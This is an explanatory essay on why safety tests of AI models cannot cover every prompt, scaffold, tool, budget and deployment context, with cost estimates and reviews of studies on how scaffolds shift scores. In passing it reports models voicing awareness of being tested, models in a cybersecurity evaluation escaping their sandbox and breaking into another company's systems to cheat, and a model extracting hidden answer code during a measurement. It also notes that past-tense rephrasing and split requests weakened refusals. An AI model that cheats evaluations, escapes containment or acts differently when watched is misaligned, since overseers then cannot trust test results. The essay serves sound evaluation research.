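# Why tests cannot cover every way an AI model can be prompted, equipped and used

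## What is being tested when an AI model is tested?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is an enormous table of numbers. A computer uses these numbers only to score what might come next in a piece of text. Something outside the model has to supply the text, pick a continuation from the scores, feed it back in and decide when to stop. Commercial products hide these steps, so it seems natural to say that "the model" wrote a program or answered a question.

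Companies and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual routine. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, devise stand-in tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or addresses the risk before release. If it fails, the developer takes this as a sign that the model is probably safe to release.

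Evaluators test a model with a particular prompt, inside particular software, with certain tools and a certain budget, because the model's table of numbers cannot be tested on its own. A complete set of these choices is called a *configuration*, and a test result describes the configuration that was tested. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) gave the same models the same tasks inside different software and concludes that a score from one setup is not a property of the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a well-known ranking of coding systems.

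### The seven factors of a configuration

Suppose someone gives a model the source code of a program and asks it to find a security flaw, such as a buffer overflow. In a buffer overflow, the program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, so an attacker can overwrite the memory next to it. Seven things about this task can change while the model stays the same.

The *prompt* is the text the model receives. A tester might ask, "Is anything wrong with this code?", or might mention buffer overflows, point to the function that reads data from the network and ask for an input that would crash it. Wording can also determine whether the model helps at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training.

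The *scaffold* is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, runs its actions and divides up its work. A simple one pastes the code into the prompt and prints the reply. A better one lets the model open files one at a time, keep notes, and test a guess and return to it later, and may set several copies of the model to work on different files. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in one benchmark with one scaffold and 71% with another.

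*Tools* are outside functions the model can call. For the flaw hunt, they might include a compiler, a debugger and a fuzzer, which is a program that feeds random inputs to another program to make it crash. With these tools, the model can run the program and observe the crash instead of having to work out what happens in memory by reading the code. Usage of the term varies. *Coding Agents Have Converged* counts tools as part of the scaffold, and in practice one person often chooses both together.

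*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour or skills. Someone could train the model on thousands of old flaws and their fixes, or train away its habit of refusing to write attacks. Strictly speaking, the result is a new table of numbers and so a new model, but it makes sense to count fine-tuning as a way of using the old model, because anyone who has that model's numbers can do it. Anyone can download the numbers of an "open-weight" model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts such models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

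*Inference compute* is the amount of computing a model may use on the task, which evaluators often count in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with a small budget may have to stop after reading a tenth of the code. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute let models use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at 71 security puzzles, and up to 100 million on a simulated break-in with 32 steps. Larger budgets raised performance substantially. Many evaluations still allow only a modest budget and a single answer, which McFadyen and colleagues liken to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They add that results at both high and low budgets matter, because the former show what a well-funded group could achieve and the latter show what people with little money could achieve.

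The outcome also depends on the *actor*, the person, group or state using the model. A beginner may not notice that a flaw the model reports is a false alarm, while a professional checks it, tells the model where it went wrong and has it try again. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's money, skills, equipment and access to a ladder. Every actor starts with part of the ladder, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. The same help from AI may therefore be enough for a state programme to cause the harm but far too little for a novice.

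*Context* is the rest of the situation, including which program the model is examining, whose it is and whether defenders are watching. CSIS points out that a safe test cannot perfectly reproduce some contexts, such as a classified network or a real crisis. A test is also itself a context, and some models can recognise that they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found this with Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model voiced awareness of being evaluated so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend.

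Published results seldom give all seven factors. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 research papers that test language models. Many recent models have a "reasoning" mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering, and that setting can matter a great deal. Of the full-text papers on such models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on or off. About half of the audited abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor say they do not know whether the missing details would have changed any particular finding, but without those details a reader cannot tell which configuration a result applies to.

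### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Tests of models measure two different things. A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when someone makes it try, such as whether it can find the overflow. A *propensity evaluation* measures what a model tends to do in a given situation. For example, if the model comes across the overflow while tidying up the code for some other purpose, the evaluation records whether it reports the flaw, ignores it or exploits it.

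Real incidents can involve both a model's capabilities and its propensities. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident is evidence of the models' capabilities, because they were able to do this, and of their propensities, because they did it when their operators had not intended it.

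The two also behave differently as quantities. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how sharply the curve rises. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability never lowers it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this shape is wrong for propensities, where too much can be as bad as too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

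P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while θ lies between l and u. These limits depend on the task. Suppose a model with a slight bias towards red things has to pick which of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the bias leads it to pick the red pot, which is wrong. If the blue pot holds $200, the model still picks the blue pot despite the same bias. A tendency that looks harmless in one situation can therefore cause failures in another, with no change in the model.

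Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards and away from four tendencies, including risk aversion, and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Predictions improved further when they combined propensities with capabilities. This is evidence that some results extend beyond the test that produced them, but the tendencies were fairly benign and the purpose-built test sets consisted of easy multiple-choice questions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) rejects using questionnaire-style answers to draw safety conclusions about what a model will tend to do once deployed. A model that picks the cautious option on a form may not be cautious when it has a debugger and a network connection.

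### Elicitation

A model that fails a capability evaluation may lack the skill, or the test may have failed to bring it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do.

METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an early account of the practice. It asks evaluators first to train the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best scaffold available and let it work at a command line. They then study its failures on a practice set of tasks and fix what they can before running the real test. Much depends on how they sort the failures. If the model refuses to look for flaws on ethical grounds, or a bug in the scaffold cuts off half the instructions, METR calls the failure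 "spurious" and has the evaluators repair it or even count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about how memory works and the evaluators see no way to fix it, the failure is "real". Other failures fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. A model that checks every line carefully may run out of tokens before it reaches the overflow, but telling it to work faster would make it do worse on other programs.

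METR presented these categories as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation along these lines. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This declaration is useful, but it is limited to the improvements evaluators can think of. Elicitation is a search for the combination of prompts, scaffolds, tools and training that works best, and evaluators stop when they run out of time or ideas. People outside the evaluation may have more of both and could find a better combination.

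### The configuration space and coverage

The *configuration space* of a model is the set of all configurations in which someone could use it. To build it, list the possible values of each factor and take every combination. The size is the product of the lengths of the lists:

N = n₁ × n₂ × … × n₇

With only three values for each of the seven factors (three prompts, three scaffolds and so on), there are 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. Models do not give the same answer every time, so evaluators usually repeat each run. Five repeats make 10,935 runs for one program with perhaps one flaw in it. An eighth factor with three values would triple that. Some combinations are impossible; for example, a novice with access only through a website cannot fine-tune the weights. But the real total is far larger, because the real lists of values are longer than three items. A prompt, for instance, can be almost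 any text.

*Coverage* is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised, so it depends on how the set is defined. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues ran all 60 combinations of six models, five benchmarks and two rules about feedback, which is 100% coverage of that set. But all 60 used the same basic scaffold, so the experiment covered almost none of the possible scaffolds. A coverage percentage also counts every member of the set equally, so tests can cover 99% of a list and still miss the one configuration an attacker would choose.

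### From a few tests to every use

The difficulty that all this creates for safety testing can be set out as an argument.

1. The configuration space of a general-purpose model is vast.
2. Results vary across it.
3. Any set of tests that evaluators can afford visits only a little of it.
4. Therefore a clean result, in which nothing dangerous turned up, is evidence only about the configurations visited, unless something licenses extending it to the others.

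One success in one configuration is enough to show that a model can find the overflow, but showing that it cannot requires a claim about every configuration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

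Doctors can reasonably prescribe a drug to people who weren't in its trial, because patients enter the trial in roughly the way later patients come to need the drug, and biology gives reasons to expect similar bodies to respond alike. A random sample of real conversations with a model could support a claim about ordinary use in the same way. It would support much weaker claims about misuse, because people who want a model to misbehave keep trying prompts until something works, rather than picking them at random. In one large competition, which the *Singapore Consensus* cites, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safety guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems.

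In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by asking what evaluators must assume: that they have thought of all the relevant routes to harm, that a model that fails the stand-in task also cannot do the dangerous one, and that elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that where nobody can justify these assumptions, it is inappropriate to infer anything about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. They see more hope for evaluating misuse by people, because evaluators can give themselves advantages that the public lacks, such as fine-tuning and versions of the model without safety training, and may then get more out of the model than an attacker would. For a model acting on its own, they see no way at present to justify the assumption that elicitation was complete.

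Drawing conclusions about untested configurations from tested ones requires a justification, and there are several candidates. Software engineers have *test adequacy criteria*, rules that say when a set of tests is enough, and some of these may carry over to AI. If trouble arises only when two or three factor values occur together, such as a certain tool with a large token budget, then a fairly short list of tests can include every such combination. If the strongest setup can do whatever any weaker one can, and it fails to find an overflow bug, nobody needs to test whether the weaker ones can find it. A search in which each result decides what to try next might reach the bad configurations without visiting most of the harmless ones. A developer can also reduce the number of possible configurations by keeping the weights private, forbidding fine-tuning and watching for attacks, as long as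 nobody steals the weights.

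## How many ways of using a model are there, and how many do tests reach?

Three values for each of seven factors make 2,187 configurations, but three is a very short list, and tools do not fit the pattern at all. A user picks one scaffold at a time but can switch on any number of tools together. A more realistic count for one model might allow 10 prompt styles, 5 scaffolds, 6 compute budgets, 8 fine-tuning states (the original and seven retrained versions), 5 kinds of actor and context, and any subset of 20 tools. Everything except the tools multiplies to

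10 × 5 × 6 × 8 × 5 = 12,000

Each tool is either on or off, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible toolsets, including the empty one. The total is

12,000 × 2²⁰ = 12,582,912,000

or about 12.6 billion configurations. Other people would choose different lengths for these lists, but tools would drive the growth in almost any version of the count. Adding one more item to each list in turn shows why.

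| Factor | Values in the count | Effect of one more on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt style | 10 | +10% |
| Scaffold | 5 | +20% |
| Compute budget | 6 | +17% |
| Fine-tuning state | 8 | +12.5% |
| Actor and context | 5 | +20% |
| Tools | 20, each on or off | +100% |

Adding one new tool doubles the total, as does adding five new scaffolds. Ten new tools bring the total to about 12.9 trillion.

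### Overcounting and undercounting

The figure of 12.6 billion is too high in one respect, because many of the toolsets are duplicates for practical purposes. For example, a calendar tool makes no difference to a model that is looking for a buffer overflow. If no task needed more than three tools, only 1,351 toolsets would be worth considering, and the total would fall to about 16.2 million.

The count is much too low in other respects. Each prompt "style" covers countless texts, and a prompt with two possible wordings in each of ten places has 1,024 versions. A compute budget can be any size, so six budgets are only a small sample of those possible. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

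Long tasks can also vary in the order of events. A person who breaks a job into ten requests can make them in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders, though many would make no sense. Within each request, the model chooses which tool to use next, and with five tools and 20 calls there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. Because the model picks these sequences rather than the user, they don't count as extra configurations, but they are one reason two runs of the same configuration can end differently.

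*Limitations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that this kind of growth makes comprehensive testing intractable, and that anyone who had explored only 0.001% of the possible interactions could hardly be confident of having found the most dangerous patterns. In the count above, 0.001% would be about 126,000 configurations, far more than evaluators normally try.

### What evaluations cost

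Agents that work for a long time are expensive to test. The Decoder reports that one 100-million-token run of AISI's simulated break-ins cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running all 12.6 billion configurations once would cost about $1.1 trillion at the highest of these prices and $15 billion at the lowest. Falling prices would help only for a while, because each new tool adds more configurations. Six new tools would multiply the number of configurations by 64, nearly cancelling the 71-fold difference between the highest and lowest prices.

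Ordinary benchmarks cost less per attempt but contain many tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and the cost of a pass through a longer benchmark with the most expensive model at over $2,200. Each pass tests one configuration once. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), where AI agents converted neuroscience data for reuse, a typical trial used 5 to 25 million tokens and took from 25 minutes to a little over an hour.

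Researchers have to divide their budgets between models, tasks, repeats and configurations, and they often spend little on configurations. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested agents on work such as identifying unknown ions in a solution. Their main experiment covered 138 pairs of a configuration and a task environment, with five trials of each. It used about 3 billion tokens and cost about $7,500 in fees for two of the three models, not counting the cost of hosting the third. Much of the variety among the pairs comes from the models and the tasks, and for any one model on any one task, the main results compare just two scaffolds. Even if all 138 pairs were different configurations of one model, they would be only one in 91 million of the 12.6 billion.

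*RestoreBench* (2026) made a similar trade-off. Its agents tried to repair power-grid models whose equations a computer had failed to solve. Each AI model faced 46 scenarios in three agent architectures on each of two grids. An attempt cost 51 cents on average, and the whole experiment cost $978. To afford that breadth, the researchers ran each combination only once, so any one result could reflect a lucky or unlucky attempt.

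For one comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each model's 350 attempts could use up to 875 million tokens in total, but all had the same token limit.

Developers can run far more tests than outsiders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. These tasks cover many contexts, but all within one product. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

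Evaluators also have to pay for the tasks themselves. CeSIA cites an evaluation of AI research skills in which the human comparison group spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing.

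In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that extends well beyond testing models. Even if METR spent all of it on $85 runs, it could buy only about 835,000, or one for every 15,000 configurations in the count.

### How long evaluators get

More money does not help much if the model is about to be released. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude to collect the access times that companies and evaluators had disclosed, and spot-checked the results. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with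 GPT-5.5 that April. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

These cases may not be typical, because many companies don't disclose how long testers get access. But they fit what testers told Axios in July 2026, that some now get days where they used to get weeks. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that usage limits on a public product may also keep evaluators without special access from running enough tests for statistically significant results.

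In three days of round-the-clock testing, evaluators could complete 144 half-hour runs one after another. If the developer allowed 1,000 such series at once, they could complete 144,000 runs, enough to test about one configuration in 87,000.

Evaluators can avoid unnecessary runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a method that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, and keeps going where uncertainty is high. But even if such methods cut the number of runs tenfold, giving the model three or four new tools would cancel the reduction.

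### Why a large number proves little by itself

Although all these fractions are tiny, testing can still work if most differences between uses leave the result unchanged or change it predictably. A thermometer, for example, can be used in endless ways, but checking it at a few temperatures is enough. The day of the week does not affect the reading, and the liquid expands steadily between the checked temperatures.

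Predictability can shrink the problem enormously. Suppose that each choice shifts a model's score by a fixed amount, whatever the other choices are:

score = baseline + prompt effect + scaffold effect + … + effect of each tool that is on

If each choice affects the score separately, 50 numbers determine the scores of all 12.6 billion configurations: one baseline, 29 for the alternatives to the first item on each of the five ordinary lists, and 20 for the tools. If every pair of choices can also have a joint effect, the number rises to 1,147, which a well-funded evaluator could still hope to estimate. Estimation becomes difficult when a result depends on many choices at once, and in the extreme case an evaluator can learn how a configuration behaves only by testing it.

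Random sampling can also cope with a large space, for some purposes. If a share p of all configurations would fail, the chance that n random tests all miss them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which drops to about 5% when p = 3/n. So after 300 random tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of configurations would fail. The size of the space does not come into it. But 1% of 12.6 billion is still 126 million configurations, and an attacker needs only one. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad configuration by random testing, evaluators would have to test 95% of the space, or about 12 billion configurations.

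The strength of the counting argument therefore depends on how much AI models' behavior changes with their setup. Some evidence suggests that many changes in setup make little difference. In Ríos-García and colleagues' statistical model of their agents' successes and failures, the AI model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the scaffold for 1.5%, and the level of detail in the tool descriptions for 0.1%. If this held everywhere, evaluators could pick any reasonable scaffold.

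This result probably does not hold everywhere. Both scaffolds were simple, and Ríos-García and colleagues note that they left out more elaborate designs, such as several agents dividing up the work. The percentages also depend on what else varied. The models ranged from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a gap that wide makes any other factor look small. Someone testing the safety of a single model is not comparing models, and needs to know how much the setup matters for that one.

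Other comparisons found differences that would have been hard to guess. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of test results, includes results for GPT-5.4 on one benchmark in three scaffolds. The model scored 45.1% in two of them and 36.6% in the third. Price did not predict the score, since the lowest-scoring scaffold cost $342 to run and the cheaper of the other two cost $111.

Results from one model may not carry over to another either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that Claude models did better with one scaffold for using websites, while OpenAI models did better with a different one. The better scaffold depended on the model, so the results can't be explained by adding a fixed effect for the scaffold to a fixed effect for the model. Rules of thumb help somewhat. On one benchmark, a scaffold built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. A rule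 that fails in a quarter of cases can help someone choose a product, but it is a weak basis for declaring untested configurations safe.

Compute looks more like temperature. Success tends to rise with the budget, so a few well-spaced budgets can show the shape of the curve. Noam Brown recommends reporting such curves instead of single scores in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so evaluators still have to draw a new curve for each model.

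A model's tendencies can distort even a measurement of its skill. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. METR also believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If so, two prompts that look interchangeable to an evaluator could lead to quite different estimates of the same model's skill.

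## How much do results change when the setup around a model changes?

The jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows, which Barnett and Thiergart cite, is probably the best-known case of a setup changing a result. The higher score came from Project Naptime in 2024, when Google security researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a better scaffold and tools such as a debugger. The case shows that a setup can make an enormous difference, but it is a poor guide to how much results usually change, because it covers one old model and one kind of task, and people quote it because it is so dramatic. Three experiments from 2026 are more informative because each varied the setup systematically across several models.

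### Safety scores with and without a scaffold

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four sets of questions. The questions measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The models answered the same questions directly and inside three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers.

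The ReAct scaffold lets a model alternate between reasoning and calling simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold has the model split the question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy, and combines the copies' outputs into a final answer.

On average, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting data, Gringras had decided that a difference of up to two percentage points would be too small to matter, and the results with ReAct and the critic were both that close to the result of asking directly.

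The averages hide much larger changes in individual tests and models. Map-reduce lowered the truthfulness score from 83.5% to 64.2% but raised the refusal score by 8.4 points. On sycophancy, the average share of answers that resisted the user's opinion barely changed, from 33.8% to 34.2%, but on the same questions Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models with usable sycophancy results changed by less than five points each.

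### How a scaffold can lose part of the question

Three of the four question sets are multiple-choice, and map-reduce handles multiple-choice questions badly. The copies that do the intermediate work ("workers") see only their part of the question, usually without the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found text that looked like answer options in 75 of the input questions. Such text reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of 148 second workers and 5 of 125 third workers. The final step gets the full question, but it also gets the workers' conclusions.

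A bias question might describe Robert and Margaret, ask which of them did something wrong, and offer "not answerable" as a third option because the passage does not say. With map-reduce, a worker that never sees the third option may argue that it was probably Robert, and the final step may then pick Robert. On ambiguous questions like this, DeepSeek V3.2 chose a biased answer 2.7% of the time when asked directly and 28.9% of the time with map-reduce.

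To check this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 bias and truthfulness questions on five models. The change recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama 4's smaller loss. Missing options seem to explain much of the loss for some models. However, the new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

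Gringras did not try this repair on the sycophancy questions, so the cause of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 is less certain. In each question, the user reveals something about their own views. Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions about half the time when it broke the questions up. It resisted the user in 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the others. Llama 4 mentioned them in about a quarter of cases. Perhaps its workers more often got a neutral question, which helped a model that nearly always agrees with the user when asked directly. But this is only a correlation, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost only 4.2 points even though it mentioned the user's views more often than Opus 4.6 did.

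The instructions inside a scaffold can matter as much as its structure. The critic barely changed the overall average, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage gives the answer. Gringras then ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With neutral instructions, accuracy on bias questions stayed within four points of the direct score for every model. With instructions to search aggressively for bias, accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models more often answered that they could not tell, even when the passage gave the answer.

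### Average effects and interactions

An *average effect* is how much a choice changes the result on average across everything else in the experiment. An *interaction* is present when the effect of one choice depends on another. For the two models that moved furthest on sycophancy, the change under map-reduce splits up like this:

change for a model = average change + that model's deviation

Opus 4.6: −16.8 = 1.0 − 17.8

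Llama 4: +18.8 = 1.0 + 17.8

For this pair, the average effect of map-reduce is an improvement of one point, which is a bad prediction for both of them.

Gringras calculates that the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. It is tempting to conclude that scaffolds hardly matter, but a small share of variance is compatible with a substantial effect. Each answer counts as either safe (1) or unsafe (0). When about 74% of answers are safe, the variance of a single answer is roughly 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The four averages of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6% have a variance of only about 0.00086. So

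share explained by scaffold ≈ 0.00086 / 0.19 ≈ 0.45%

even though one of the scaffolds produces an extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

By the same measure, the choice of model explains just 1.5%. Yet among the models given all four tests, direct scores ranged from 67.0% for Llama 4 to 85.2% for Opus 4.6, a difference most people would probably consider important. The benchmark's share is large mostly because some question sets are much harder than others. When asked directly, models gave the desired answer to 90.8% of the bias questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy questions.

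In this experiment, the effect of a scaffold depended mostly on the model and benchmark it was used with. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark explains 1.5% of the variance, the one between scaffold and model 0.5%, and the three-way interaction about 0.8%. Together they make up roughly 85% of the variance that involves scaffolds. For DeepSeek V3.2 on truthfulness, the best and worst setups were 47.5 points apart.

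The results for ReAct and the critic are mildly reassuring for anyone worried that published safety scores are systematically too high because companies tested their models without a scaffold. But the average depends on which scaffolds an experimenter includes. Without map-reduce, the share explained by scaffold type would have been close to zero, and with several more scaffolds that lose answer options, it would have been much larger.

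An evaluator who has to decide whether one model is safe in one product needs the result for that combination, so the interactions matter most. With 69 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold to compare with direct use, a few sizeable differences would appear by chance, but the two large sycophancy shifts are each more than five standard errors from zero, which is too large to be chance.

The models' underlying behaviour may not have changed as much as their scores. In a separate test, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 42.1% of the time on the multiple-choice questions and 75.0% on the open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 went from 57.1% to 60.0%, so their ranking reversed. Part of this difference may come from the grading, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open-ended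 ones.

Grading errors can also inflate the differences between setups. Gringras tested commercial agent frameworks and found a 48-point gap between two of them on factual questions. The grading program had been treating the pronoun "I" as the letter of an answer, and fixing this cut the gap to 15 points.

None of this tests dangerous capabilities, and the small average effect of ReAct is particularly weak evidence about them. The questions were short and self-contained. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, and the models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with complete records. A scaffold has little chance to help with such questions, whereas a model attacking a computer network can do almost nothing without tools. In the result closest to misuse, Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe requests when given them directly but 83.2% with map-reduce.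 This suggests that splitting up a request can weaken a model's safeguards, though it does not show whether the resulting answers would help anyone do harm.

### Different scaffolds suit different models

Longer tasks can show whether interactions also affect what models can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* used a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web or reading files. Five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times each, in three scaffolds.

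One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In another, which I will call plan-and-check, the model plays three roles: it plans, acts, and then rates its answer and tries again if necessary. In the plan-first scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out. These are the shares of Level 2 questions that each model answered correctly, leaving out attempts that failed because of one particular software fault:

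| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-check | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus 4.7 scores 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. A different model scores highest in each column, so a tester who used only one scaffold could have ranked any of three models first.

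The software fault makes the size of the Claude gaps uncertain. Anthropic's servers returned an error code that its own software library could not interpret, which ruined 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus 4.7 shrinks to 14 points and the model no longer leads in the plan-and-check column. That is too harsh, because some of the attempts might have succeeded. But leaving them out may make the scores too high. The fault arose after the software had trimmed a run's history, which happens in long runs, and long runs may involve harder questions. The true gap is probably between the two estimates.

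The ReAct scaffold came with a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor instead. The 28-point difference therefore reflects a change in both scaffold and tools, as did the jump in Project Naptime. The combined effect still matters to an evaluator, who has to choose both, but it does not show how much of the difference came from each.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus 4.7's scores with them differed by only about one point. But Haiku 4.5 did 26 points better with plan-and-check, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did 11 points better with plan-first. Counting faulty attempts as wrong reduces Haiku's gap to 20 points and leaves Gemini's unchanged, because Gemini had none. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that the best scaffold depends on the model, which is a problem for any plan to test only the strongest setup.

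*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested a prediction, made before the experiment, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, and rejected it. Had the prediction held, evaluators could have worried less about the choice of scaffold with each generation of models. Within the Claude family, it did hold on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or Opus may have been so close to the maximum on the easier questions that no scaffold could make much difference.

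I would not put much weight on this rejection as a finding about scaffolds alone, because the tools also changed in the comparison it relies on. Between the two planning scaffolds, the gaps on the harder questions were 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as predicted. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a top model, had a gap of 11 points. The safest conclusion is that evaluators can't assume the problem will go away as models improve.

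The questions in this benchmark are harmless, and the models ran with their reasoning modes off, so the exact numbers will not carry over to tests of hacking or weapons knowledge. But those tests could also greatly underestimate what a model can do. An evaluator who had tried Opus 4.7 only with ReAct would have concluded that it could answer 56% of the harder questions, about 20 points behind GPT-5.5. If a safety decision had depended on whether the model could reach 70%, the choice of setup could have determined the outcome.

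### Larger budgets help with some tasks and not others

McFadyen and colleagues used one basic scaffold and varied the token budget. In their main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 had budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly 10 to 1,000 times typical defaults. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the runs, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right.

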